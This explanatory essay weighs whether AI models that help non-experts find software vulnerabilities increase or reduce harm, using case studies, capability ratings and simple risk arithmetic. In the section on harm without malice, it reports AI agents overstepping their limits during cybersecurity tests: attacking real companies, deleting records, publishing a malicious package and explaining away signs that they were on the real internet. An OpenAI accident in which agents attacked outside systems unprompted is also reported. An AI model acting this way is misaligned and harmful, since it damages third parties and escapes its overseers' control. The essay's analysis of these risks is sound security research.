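# Does AI That Helps Non-Experts Find Software Vulnerabilities Make Security Worse?

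## What the question means, and how a software flaw becomes an attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do what its owner forbids, such as opening a private file or giving a stranger control of a website. Finding vulnerabilities used to take specialist training. Some specialists worked for criminals or governments that wanted to break into other people's computers, and others worked for the companies and volunteers who write and repair software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help people without that training find vulnerabilities. Security researchers and AI companies disagree about whether this makes the people who depend on software safer or more exposed to attack.

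*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes one such search. Greg Otto, who covers security for the news site CyberScoop and had no coding experience, decided in October 2026 to see whether he could find a flaw. He found one in six hours, using two free models. He ruled out abandoned programs, where a find would help nobody, and heavily inspected ones such as Linux. Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested looking between these extremes, and he settled on plugins, the add-ons that outside developers write for WordPress, a program for running websites. He chose WPIDE, a file manager and code editor that more than 40,000 sites use. At first he followed the model's instructions exactly, treating terms he did not know "like directions on a map". The flaw he found could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into changing the site. A company that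 handles such reports confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it now has a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

### From flaw to fix, or to attack

At first, a search like this one yields only a suspicion that some code is wrong. The finder then has to prove it, usually by showing the flaw at work. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and attackers and defenders can use the same one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that defenders need exploits too, because running one against repaired software helps show whether the repair works. Otto (2026) writes in *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* that he had his proof on 30 October and reported the flaw the same day.

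Until that report the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers, the people able to fix it, do not yet know about. A maintainer may be a lone volunteer or a team at Microsoft. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and gives the maintainer a fixed time, often 90 days, to act before the details become public. This custom assumes that discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw while the maintainer works on it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models can do in this field, states this assumption and cites a 2017 estimate of rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. The estimate is about 5.7% a year for zero-days in private hands.

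WPIDE's maintainers released a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, on 8 November, nine days after the report. The CVE record followed on 10 November with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. A closely related flaw in the same plugin had been public since 2 July, but the first patch had fixed only part of the problem, so site owners who installed it stayed exposed without knowing. CSET describes this kind of mistake, in which a developer blocks one way of using a flaw but leaves its cause in place. In one count that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully.

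A publicly known vulnerability is called an n-day, and it remains exploitable on every system whose owner has not installed the patch. Otto published his technical report on 23 November, after owners had had fifteen days to update. The report publicly described the flaw in the software that the remaining owners were still running.

Attackers do not always exploit severe known flaws. The flaw from July also scored 8.8, but OffSeq's *CVE-2026-57766* (2026), a threat database entry, showed no known exploitation by 14 November, more than four months later. It estimated a 0.2% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days.

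If the finder had been malicious, he would have told nobody, the nine days would never have started, and the flaw would have stayed open on all the affected sites until someone else found it. It is less clear what he could have done with it. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of traces that attackers left behind, found that novices with AI built malicious tools, but the tools were limited and so was their success, and prior skill made a large difference. He could also have tried to sell the flaw. *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (Kues, 2026) compares that price with the $25 that Kues, an experienced researcher, spent to find such a flaw in WordPress with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. A flaw in one plugin would presumably sell for far less.

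A flaw that an attacker keeps secret may also lose its value sooner than the old estimate of rediscovery suggests, because researchers could find and report the same flaw. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes how researchers at two security firms built an automated search in three days. The search found more than 300 critical zero-days in WordPress plugins in 72 hours, at about $20 each. The researchers checked every one by hand and disclosed it responsibly.

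A careless actor, someone who means no harm but causes it, could have done damage more quickly. If the reporter had posted his discovery on 30 October, attackers would have known of it before any patch existed. The maintainers would probably have hurried, but they would have needed to be very fast. The median time to a mass attack was five hours for the most easily exploited WordPress flaws, according to research cited in *webhosting today february 2026 security update* (Webhosting.today, 2026). *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) describes a case from September in which attacks began within hours of publication.

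Something close to the careless case happened in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, and that attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, describes researchers racing to patch the flaw while details leaked online and attempted exploits surged. A flaw can also be published before it is fixed even when the finder is careful. Patchstack, the company that handled the WPIDE report, found that 46% of the WordPress vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 had no fix by the time they were published.

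Responsible conduct by the finder may not prevent an attack either. Kues held back his write-up over a weekend so that site owners could upgrade first. The day after the write-up appeared, Constantin (2026), in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*, reported mass attacks on the flaws, which WordPress had already patched. Constantin also reported that AI had helped both to find the weakness and to turn it into an attack.

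### Uplift, and what "net dangerous" means

A non-expert here is a person who could not find or use a vulnerability without help. The CyberScoop reporter and many ordinary programmers fit this definition. Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with access to an AI model and what the same person can do without it.

One diary is not enough to measure uplift, because we don't know what Otto would have found in the same six hours with a search engine, and people who try and find nothing seldom write articles about it. He was also a rather well-placed beginner, since years around the industry had taught him what a vulnerability is and what sort of target to leave alone. His target may also have been easy, given the half-finished repair. The case does show that a person who cannot code can start from nothing and find a confirmed, severe flaw in an afternoon's work. We can learn how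 typical he is from trials that compare novices who have a model with novices who don't.

There is reason to expect that he is not an exception. CSET observes that most vulnerabilities people discover each year are variants of patterns already on record, and language models learn from text that describes those patterns many times. There is also usually something left for the next person to find, because no tool, with or without AI, can certify all software as free of vulnerabilities. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any procedure that decides non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs do. One such question is whether any input can lead a program into a state an attacker could use.

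The same uplift reaches people with opposite aims. It helps attackers, and it helps the careless. It also helps maintainers, as well as reviewers, meaning anyone who checks code for flaws on its owner's behalf, whether or not they have training in security. To call a gain in capability a net danger is to claim that expected harm is higher with the gain than without it, after counting the attacks it prevents. For a group of people P and a period T, write

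Δ(P, T) = E[harm to P during T with the gain] − E[harm to P during T without it],

where E stands for the expected value, which weights each possible loss by its probability. The gain is a net danger for P over T when Δ is greater than zero.

The comparison is between two versions of the same period, one with the gain and one without, though people often compare this year with last year instead. Attacks could rise in 2027 because more businesses moved online, but Δ would still be negative if the gain prevented more attacks than it caused. The version without the gain still includes last year's models and all the ordinary hacking tools. Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds to the risk that existing tools already pose. It can be small even when the model is very capable, if an equally capable one is already free to download.

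The sign of Δ can differ between groups and between periods. A large number of newly published flaws could badly hurt a hospital this year if its equipment gets updates late or never, because attackers can read about flaws the hospital cannot fix. People who use a browser that updates itself might be better off in five years because of the same discoveries, since the flaws were found and the fixes arrived overnight. Anyone who answers yes or no to whether such AI makes security worse is therefore assuming a particular group and period, often without saying so.

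People in this debate often conflate three claims: that the gain from AI helps attackers, that it helps attackers more than defenders, and that harm rises as a result. An example with invented numbers shows how the claims differ. A program contains 100 vulnerabilities. In a year without the gain, attackers find 5 of them at random, and maintainers find and patch 20 before attackers can exploit them. On average, 80% of the attackers' finds therefore still work, leaving 4 usable flaws that each do the same damage.

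Now everyone gets a better model. Attackers find 12 flaws, and maintainers patch 60 in time. On average, 40% of the attackers' finds still work, which leaves them 4.8 usable flaws and raises harm by a fifth. Harm rises even though maintainers tripled their finds while attackers multiplied theirs by only 2.4. If maintainers patch 70 instead, attackers have only 3.6 usable flaws and harm falls, although they still find more than twice as many flaws as before. Patches don't protect users who never install them, so those users' exposure rises from 5 flaws to 12 in both cases, not counting the added risk from anyone who learns of a flaw by reading its patch.

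Conversely, if attackers already have more known flaws than they have time to use, a large gain in their ability to find new ones may barely change the number of break-ins. Evidence that a model helps attackers therefore establishes only the first claim. Showing that the model increases harm also requires facts about how fast maintainers fix flaws, who installs the fixes, and what was limiting attackers before.

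### What the models can do

The fullest account of the models' abilities is a survey by Lbath and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland. They rate the models separately on four tasks: finding a vulnerability, proving that it is real, patching it, and checking that the patch is correct. Patching is mainly defensive, but both attackers and defenders can use the other three.

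Their scale of autonomy, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, measures how much of the task remains with the human. At A0 the system contributes nothing. At A1 it advises a person who carries out every action, and at A2 it performs steps that the person specifies. From A3 up, the system is an agent, a language model that runs tools and carries out many steps by itself. At A3 a human still sets up each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. An A4 agent finishes the task on a given target with no human intervention. An A5 agent also chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods. The first steps of the WPIDE search, in which the reporter typed what Gemini told him to, look like A1.

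A second scale, for correctness, measures precision, the share of delivered results that prove correct when the maintainer or an independent party checks them. At C0, most results are wrong, and the autonomy level does not count. C1, "capable", means most are correct. C2, "expert", means they are correct as often as an expert's would be, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. C3 means expert precision on code that specialists and automated tools had already examined for years.

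The survey also records who can get hold of each system, from its makers alone to anyone at all. That last case is the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so that its maker can neither withdraw it nor supervise its use. On direct evidence from real software, the highest ratings on 7 November 2026 were these:

| Task | Makers only | Selected partners | Anyone who signs up | Open-weight |
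|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A5, capable | A4, expert on audited code | A4, expert | A4, expert |
| Proving | A5, capable | A4, expert on audited code | A4, expert | A4, expert |
| Patching | A4, expert | A4, expert | A4, capable | A2, expert |
| Checking a patch | A4, expert | A4, expert | A4, capable | A3, capable |

The A5 entries are based on an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside companies' systems without human direction. Over days to weeks, the agents found and exploited unknown flaws in those systems. The partner entries for finding and proving are based on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

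The right-hand column matters most for the question of non-experts, but its top rating rests on results from only one production codebase. On that codebase, 94.5% of the reports from a system built around the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and supporting software on code whose flaws nobody had yet published, which guards against a model repeating a vulnerability from its training data. The rating just below, A4 at capable precision, has firmer support because the makers of the Chrome browser confirmed in April 2026 vulnerabilities that an agent running on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had reported.

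Galea Curmi and Wilde also found that some cheaper models performed about as well as frontier models at a tenth of the cost or less. Detailed instructions and a map of how the code fits together helped the weaker models most, raising their severity-weighted yield by 20% to 86%, compared with 2% for the frontier model in the comparison. A beginner is unlikely to build such support alone, but the study's basic scanning software is free to use.

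Precision doesn't account for the flaws a system misses. Lbath and colleagues had good reason to use it, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in a real program. Galea Curmi and Wilde's results suggest how much a system can miss. Of the 265 distinct flaws confirmed across all their runs, the most productive set-up found 60.4% in two runs, and 14.3% were found with only one model. A maintainer who checks a program with one good model and fixes everything it reports may still leave a flaw that an attacker will find with a different model.

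The ratings also describe the best results anyone has demonstrated, and the reports maintainers receive can be much less reliable. About 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, proved valid in 2025, compared with 97% in a recent project at the encryption library wolfSSL. The survey itself also relied on AI. Claude models read the most promising of 53,057 sources in full and proposed the ratings, including those for Anthropic's own systems. Two of the human authors then reviewed every step, agreeing with the proposed autonomy level for 90% of the steps they kept and correcting the rest.

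Lbath and colleagues' ratings go only as far as proving that a flaw is real. They don't cover what an attacker does afterwards, such as moving through a company's network or getting money out of it, so a rating of "A4, expert" doesn't show whether a beginner could carry out a whole attack. The researchers also compare the ratings with a decade of public records, in which disclosures more than doubled in 2026 while the times to fix and to attack barely changed. Few of those records list the tool used to find the flaw, so nobody can yet say how much of the rise comes from language models.

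## The case that every gain is a danger

The most pessimistic view of these abilities is that any gain in them does more harm than good once non-experts can use it. The argument has five premises:

1. Finding a usable vulnerability took scarce skill, and the lack of it held back many people who would have done harm.
2. Help for non-experts removes that brake for everyone who has access to the model.
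3. Some of the people with access are malicious or careless.
4. Some of the malicious and careless people will act.
5. Defence does not make up for the harm they do, because an attacker needs only one open flaw and a defender has to close them all.

The first four premises establish only that a gain adds some harm. Suppose N people get access to a better model. A share m of them are malicious or careless, a share a of those people act, and each one who acts causes harm h on average. The added harm is

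N × m × a × h,

which is above zero unless one of the factors is exactly zero. With millions of users, none of them is likely to be. But the product would also be above zero for a gain that prevented a thousand attacks for every one it caused. The word "net" therefore rests on the premise about defence.

### Was skill the brake?

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, sets out most of the first four premises in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). He recalls that in 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. This was partly bravado, but breaking into systems did require skill then. "Script kiddies", who ran attack tools that other people had written, needed much less, and AI is now widening the gap between what people understand and what they can do. Schneier worries about the number of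 newcomers, and also that people who get the ability from a chatbot skip the long training that teaches a moral code. He credits such training for the rarity of murderous doctors, since any doctor knows how to poison someone untraceably.

One commenter on the essay suggested instead that teachers fail students they consider dangerous, and that people bent on harm seldom have the patience for a decade of study. If so, the training screens people more than it improves them. Under either explanation, a chatbot would remove that safeguard.

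Attackers' behaviour gives some support to the idea that effort has held them back. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predict that, because developing an exploit takes a lot of work up front, mass attackers will use only one vulnerability per version of a program, choose easy ones, and be slow to take up new ones. They found this pattern in a large set of recorded attacks. If the work involved has limited what attackers do, a tool that reduces it should lead to more attacks.

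Criminals' own conversations offer evidence against this view. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that technical skill matters little to success there. Newcomers use ready-made scripts or pay for attacks as a service, and the less skilled ones found AI coding tools not much better than the scripts. After January 2026, many forum members began using Claude, mostly for ordinary programming, but beginners complained that they still couldn't get useful results.

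This is good evidence against the first premise as a description of bulk cybercrime, but weaker evidence about attacks that need a newly found flaw. Hughes and colleagues did not study governments or serious organised crime, and they point out that new kinds of exploit rarely come from the forums. A model that could find new vulnerabilities would therefore give forum members something their old scripts do not. There is at least one sign of this happening elsewhere. In May, Google announced the first known case in which attackers developed a zero-day exploit with AI (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*).

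Attacks might also be limited by how few people want to carry them out. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that well-paid software jobs draw capable people away from crime, and that the risk of arrest deters others. If few people want to attack anyone, giving millions of people the ability creates few attackers. However, Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make the risk of arrest a weaker deterrent. Investigators identify attackers partly by their habits, such as the code they reuse and the hours they work, and an attack that an AI system writes and runs may show none of these.

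Malicious users exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike makes the strongest claim about what access alone can do. "Anyone can be a super-hacker now," he told the Washington Post after an amateur allegedly broke into at least nine South Korean banks, according to Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026). If few users intend harm, m is small and the added harm is small too, but not zero.

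### The targets nobody had time for

A second argument for danger is that many organisations with poor defences have survived because skilled attackers had no time for them. Murphy and Stone call these "trailing-edge organizations" and cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in security during the past year. Managers of poorly defended organisations were in effect relying on nobody bothering to attack them, and for most of them this worked.

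The 2016 Uber theft shows how many opportunities attackers were passing up. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, Sanabria (2026) recounts that the thieves used a program to test leaked passwords and found more than 100,000 working logins to private code repositories. They started with the companies that had the most popular websites. When they were arrested, 99.997% of the logins were still unused.

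Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain the neglect with a simple model of an attack's value:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker expects to take in an average of $2 from each of a program's 10,000 users, or $20,000 in total. If a specialist's time costs $30,000, the attacker would lose $10,000, so he leaves the program alone. If a model does the same work for $500, he makes $19,500, even though the users are no more careless than before. A program with 10 million users would have been worth attacking at either price, which is why attackers concentrated on popular software. The search of WordPress plugins, at about $20 per flaw, suggests that the lower price is realistic, at least for finding flaws.

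Carlini and colleagues add that attackers can tolerate unreliable models. If 10% of the exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of their income. A maintainer can't tolerate a failed repair as easily.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS judged the attackers' own skill to be low to medium, and they relied on commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools. When they met a well-defended system, they moved on to a less protected one.

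But the attackers got into the firewalls through weak passwords and exposed login pages, and Amazon did not see them exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software. The attackers' notes record attempts to exploit known flaws in other products. These mostly failed, often because the owner had installed the patch or the flaw didn't affect the version in use.

The neglected-targets argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that attackers lacked the skill to find flaws. Attackers who leave 100,000 working logins unused already have plenty of ways in but are short of labour. A model that carries out attacks therefore threatens a small company more than a model that only finds new vulnerabilities. The same models do both, so small companies have reason to worry, but their worry isn't evidence that help with finding flaws is what endangers them.

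These companies also benefit less from AI's use in defence, because they install patches late or never. Murphy and Stone conclude that for an organisation that barely defends itself, it hardly matters whether AI favours attack or defence in general.

### Harm without malice

Few people intend harm, but careless people can also cause it, and there may be far more of them. Someone who finds a flaw with a chatbot's help may publish it before a patch exists, because they don't know that the custom is to report it privately first or because they want the credit immediately.

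Wrong reports do harm more slowly. A model can write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a sender who can't read the code has no way to tell. The maintainer may then spend hours checking a report that took the sender minutes, while reports of real flaws wait in the same queue. In one bad case, only 5% of the reports sent to curl in 2025 proved valid.

Fixes can also go wrong. Murphy and Stone point out that a repair can introduce a new vulnerability. A patch may leave part of the original flaw open, as the first one for WPIDE did. A non-expert who accepts a model's patch because the program still runs has not checked for either problem.

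The most direct harm comes from running an agent against somebody else's system. A curious beginner might ask an agent to check a shop's website for flaws, and it might copy customer records to prove that it had found a flaw. Even specialists have failed to keep agents within the systems they were meant to test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the set-up and left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

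Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August. The July announcement, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), therefore covered only the other three. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to the models, which explained away signs that they were on the real internet, but it believes proper isolation would have prevented all four.

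Anthropic at least kept records, searched them and told the victims. A beginner running an agent on a laptop might do none of that, and might never learn that anything had happened. But these models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, and their instructions in the exercises were to attack. Someone who asks for help with their own website is in a different position, so the incidents are better evidence that specialists make mistakes than they are of how often ordinary use goes wrong.

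### One open flaw is enough

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave the classic statement of the premise about defence 25 years ago in *Why Information Security is Hard*. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the first year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's.

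Anderson's arithmetic overstates how much Brian would find. Ten million hours is 1% of a billion, so he would find about 10,000 bugs and have only a 1% chance of finding the one that matters, despite having ten thousand times Paddy's resources. He also reports so many bugs that, in Anderson's telling, Microsoft stops reading his messages, even though the reports are correct.

Anderson considered some ways out of the trap. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers to keep up his rate of useful finds. Recruiting them would have been a serious obstacle in 2001, but a language model could now do much of their work. Defenders might also remove many bugs with a single change, such as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run), or make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely. AI could help with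 both, and a defender who could search most of the code would escape the trap. That possibility is central to the view that danger comes first and safety later.

The premise also asks too much of defenders. They have to close every flaw to make a break-in impossible, but they can make one less likely by closing some of them. Suppose a program has 10 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each. His chance of finding at least one is

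1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A better model doubles his chance with each flaw to 10%. If nobody fixes anything, his overall chance rises to 65%. If the maintainers use the same model to close five flaws, his overall chance is 41%, almost what it was at the start. If they close six, it falls to 34%, although four flaws remain open.

The picture of one determined intruder against one defender misrepresents attacks made in bulk. Cormac Herley points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that with two billion internet users, even two million attackers would be outnumbered a thousand to one. Most people ignore most security advice and still are not regularly harmed, which would be impossible if every open flaw led to an attack.

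Herley thinks cost is the main limit on attacks. An attacker after money has to find victims worth the effort, and he usually can't tell who they are. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable and he needs one success in every 20 attempts, he needs a visible trait that is 500 times as common among the profitable people as among the rest. Then he has to turn access into cash. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to move the money on before the bank notices.

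Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth. That was a fair argument in 2011, but language models are good at this kind of tedious research. Carlini and colleagues gave models half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. With no human help, a model found material that could be used for blackmail, including an executive's affair with another employee. The cheaper models could search the whole collection for around $60 to $100.

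Herley's argument shows that an open flaw doesn't by itself lead to harm. It is less reassuring about the future, because it depends on attackers' costs, which AI is reducing. Neither he nor Anderson gives a reason to think that the attacks AI adds will always outweigh the ones it prevents.

### Counting both sides

The pessimist has to prove that every gain in capability adds more harm than it prevents. In an example with invented numbers, a new model enables 100 malicious users who could not have attacked anyone before. Ten per cent of them succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million, so the gain adds $10 million of harm. Reviewers and maintainers use the same model to find and fix an extra 2,000 flaws. Attackers would have used 1% of those flaws, at a cost to victims of $0.6 million each, so the gain also prevents $12 million of harm.

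The gain is then safe on balance, because it prevents $2 million more harm than it causes. If maintainers manage only half the extra fixes, they prevent $6 million of harm and the same model becomes a net danger. The break-even point is about 1,667 fixes. If the gain also brings in 1,000 careless users, each with a 0.5% chance of causing $1 million of damage, they add $5 million of expected harm, which is more than the original $2 million margin.

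| Case | Harm added | Harm prevented | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 extra fixes | $10 million | $12 million | −$2 million |
| 1,000 extra fixes | $10 million | $6 million | +$4 million |
| 2,000 extra fixes, with careless users | $15 million | $12 million | +$3 million |

The example leaves out the people who were already attacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes them by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, with and without AI. If 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, they make 10,000 in total. If a gain then brings 100 newcomers and raises everyone's attempts to 12, the total rises 32% to 13,200, with only 10% more attackers. Harm may not rise in proportion, since the extra attempts may be the least promising.

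The newcomers may also be less varied than their number suggests. If 100 beginners ask the same model about the same program, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and a single patch could defeat most of them. The expected number of successes before the patch is still ten, but there may be hardly any after it. Another reader of Schneier's essay went further, arguing that even a vast increase in the number of script kiddies makes no difference because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is too strong, since they don't all use the same tools.

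Nobody knows the values of these quantities, and the net effect on security could be harmful or beneficial within a range that most people would find plausible. The claim that every gain is a danger would have to hold across that whole range.

### "Any gain" and "this gain, now"

The argument implies that security textbooks and the tools that have long scanned websites for known flaws were harmful too. Both gave people new abilities, some of those people were malicious, and defenders have never fixed every flaw. Anyone who thinks textbooks and scanners did more good than harm has to reject one of the premises or explain why AI is different.

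Schneier's point about training could distinguish AI from textbooks, because a student who works through a textbook for years may pick up the profession's norms along the way. It doesn't distinguish AI from scanners, which anyone can run without training. The pessimist could instead count only the marginal risk, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) does by comparing a model with public documents, search engines and ordinary software. The pessimist then doesn't have to judge textbooks and scanners. But this also weakens the claim about AI, since a new model that is no better than an existing free one adds no marginal risk.

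The claim that every gain is dangerous also fails if there is a single exception, and exceptions are easy to imagine. Maintainers might get a better model a year before everyone else and use it to check every release. By the time attackers got the same model, much of what it could find would be gone. The claim that the current gain is dangerous is far easier to defend, because it only needs to be true of today's software, slow updates and available models.

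Anderson comes closest to the general claim. He thought attack was "simply easier than defense", but he was writing about computer security in 2001, and he proposed remedies. Schneier accepts that AI will give unskilled people dangerous abilities, and he doubts that safeguards can prevent this for long, because people will share models that have none. Yet he also writes that the benefit of models that find and fix flaws "will be enormous", and he predicts volatility, with people doing both wonderful and horrible things. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an earlier essay on his blog, comes closer to making the claim about the present. It warns that attacks could outpace our ability to handle them, and that we can no longer assume we will have time to patch.

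Murphy and Stone argue for a stronger version, but only for organisations with weak defences. They accept that companies such as Google may find and fix flaws in their code before releasing it. None of these writers argues that every gain is a net danger.

Some who share the alarm want the models to become more capable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns of automated attacks that spread faster than people can respond, and calls for teaching AI agents to hack as a defence. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps less skilled attackers. It advises AI companies to continue developing advanced cyber capabilities but avoid enabling new attackers. That advice assumes that a company can control who gets those capabilities,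 which it can't do once it has released a model for anyone to download.

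## The case that defenders gain more

Optimists accept that AI helps attackers but argue that it is more useful to the people who write and repair software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in its April 2026 announcement *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Mozilla argues that attackers had an advantage because some flaws were so hard to find. Automated tools found others with little effort, but these came to light only when skilled people read the code. An attacker could spend months on that work, because a single flaw might be enough, but Mozilla could not do the same for the whole browser. If a machine can find whatever a skilled person can, both kinds of flaw become easy to find, and Anderson's defender, who could never search enough of the code, could now do so. Mozilla reports that it has not yet come across a kind of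 flaw that people can find and Claude Mythos Preview can't.

Making vulnerabilities easier to find helps attackers too, so the argument also needs a reason why the software's owner, meaning the company or maintainers who control the code, should benefit more.

### What the owner has that an attacker lacks

The owner of closed software has the source code, while an attacker usually has only the compiled program, which is much harder to read. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* lists direct access to the code as one of two structural advantages for defenders. The other is that defenders can use the most capable models before attackers get open-weight models that are as good. (OpenAI sells the models it recommends here.) Anyone can read open-source code, but the maintainers still know better than an outsider what the program is supposed to allow.

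The owner can also search before anyone else has the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner and the attackers each find a given flaw at an average rate of 0.5 times a year, and that the owner has six months to search before release. The chance that attackers find the flaw first is

e^(−0.5 × 0.5) × 0.5, or about 39%.

The first factor is the chance that the flaw is still there at release, and the second is the attackers' chance of finding it first after that, when both sides search at the same speed. If a better model triples both speeds, the second factor stays at 0.5, but the flaw is less likely to still be there at release. The attackers' overall chance falls to e^(−1.5 × 0.5) × 0.5, or about 24%. This calculation ignores the time a repair takes. The lower chance also doesn't apply to code already in use, because defenders have no time to search before release. The attackers'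 chance is then 50% at either speed, and the better model lets them find the flaw sooner.

A repair also scales better than an exploit. The software's owner writes it once and it protects every user who installs it, while an attacker has to reach his victims and make each break-in profitable.

The software's owner also doesn't need to test in secret. Mozilla can crash Firefox on its own machines as often as it likes and ask outsiders to help, while an attacker who probes a company's live website may set off an alarm. This advantage is smaller for a program that anyone can download, since attackers can test their own copy in private.

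Finally, the owner can stop work on a flaw earlier than an attacker can. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by three Mozilla engineers, explains that Mozilla rates a flaw as severe when it produces certain recognisable kinds of crash. The engineers assume that someone could exploit the flaw with enough effort, and they fix it without building an exploit to find out. An attacker has to build the exploit, which in Firefox usually means combining several flaws, because the browser runs each website's code in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges.

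Software owners can benefit even if they have little security training. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Helpful or Harmful?* that general developers often lack the expertise to repair vulnerabilities. A model can therefore help a programmer who has never learned to spot a missing permission check about as much as it helps a novice attacker, and the programmer is allowed to change the code.

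Josh Aas (2026), a co-founder of the non-profit behind the web security service Let's Encrypt, expects the average defender to catch up with the best ones. He writes that Firefox and Chrome probably introduced flaws at about the same rate, but that Chrome had far more resources for finding them, and that AI is closing that gap. Defenders only benefit if they run the search, though, and a programmer with a deadline may put it off for months while an attacker has a reason to start today.

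### The precedent of fuzzing

Fuzzing is an earlier example of a tool that attackers could use as easily as software owners could. It is automated testing in which one program feeds another a huge number of damaged files or messages and records which ones make it crash. Attackers had equal access to it, yet large projects made it a routine part of their defence. Google's OSS-Fuzz, for example, fuzzes open-source projects continuously. In a study of OSS-Fuzz covering 23,907 bugs, Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fixed 71% within 90 days.

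Results were worse where reports arrived faster than maintainers could handle them. Linux kernel developers fixed only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated fuzzing system, within 90 days.

Fuzzing also misses a lot. Mozilla found that coverage was uneven because some parts of its browser were harder to fuzz. Ways of escaping the sandbox were especially hard to find. For years, fuzzers missed a flaw in how Firefox lays out tables, although a very small test file could trigger it.

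Other flaws never cause a crash. For example, a fuzzer won't detect that a shop's website shows one customer another customer's invoices. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) notes that automatic detectors exist for memory errors but not for flaws in logins, permissions and program logic.

Language models can reason about those flaws, and they also reduce the work that fuzzing takes. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes how engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used a model to build a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points in less than a day. The firm estimates that this would take at least several weeks by hand.

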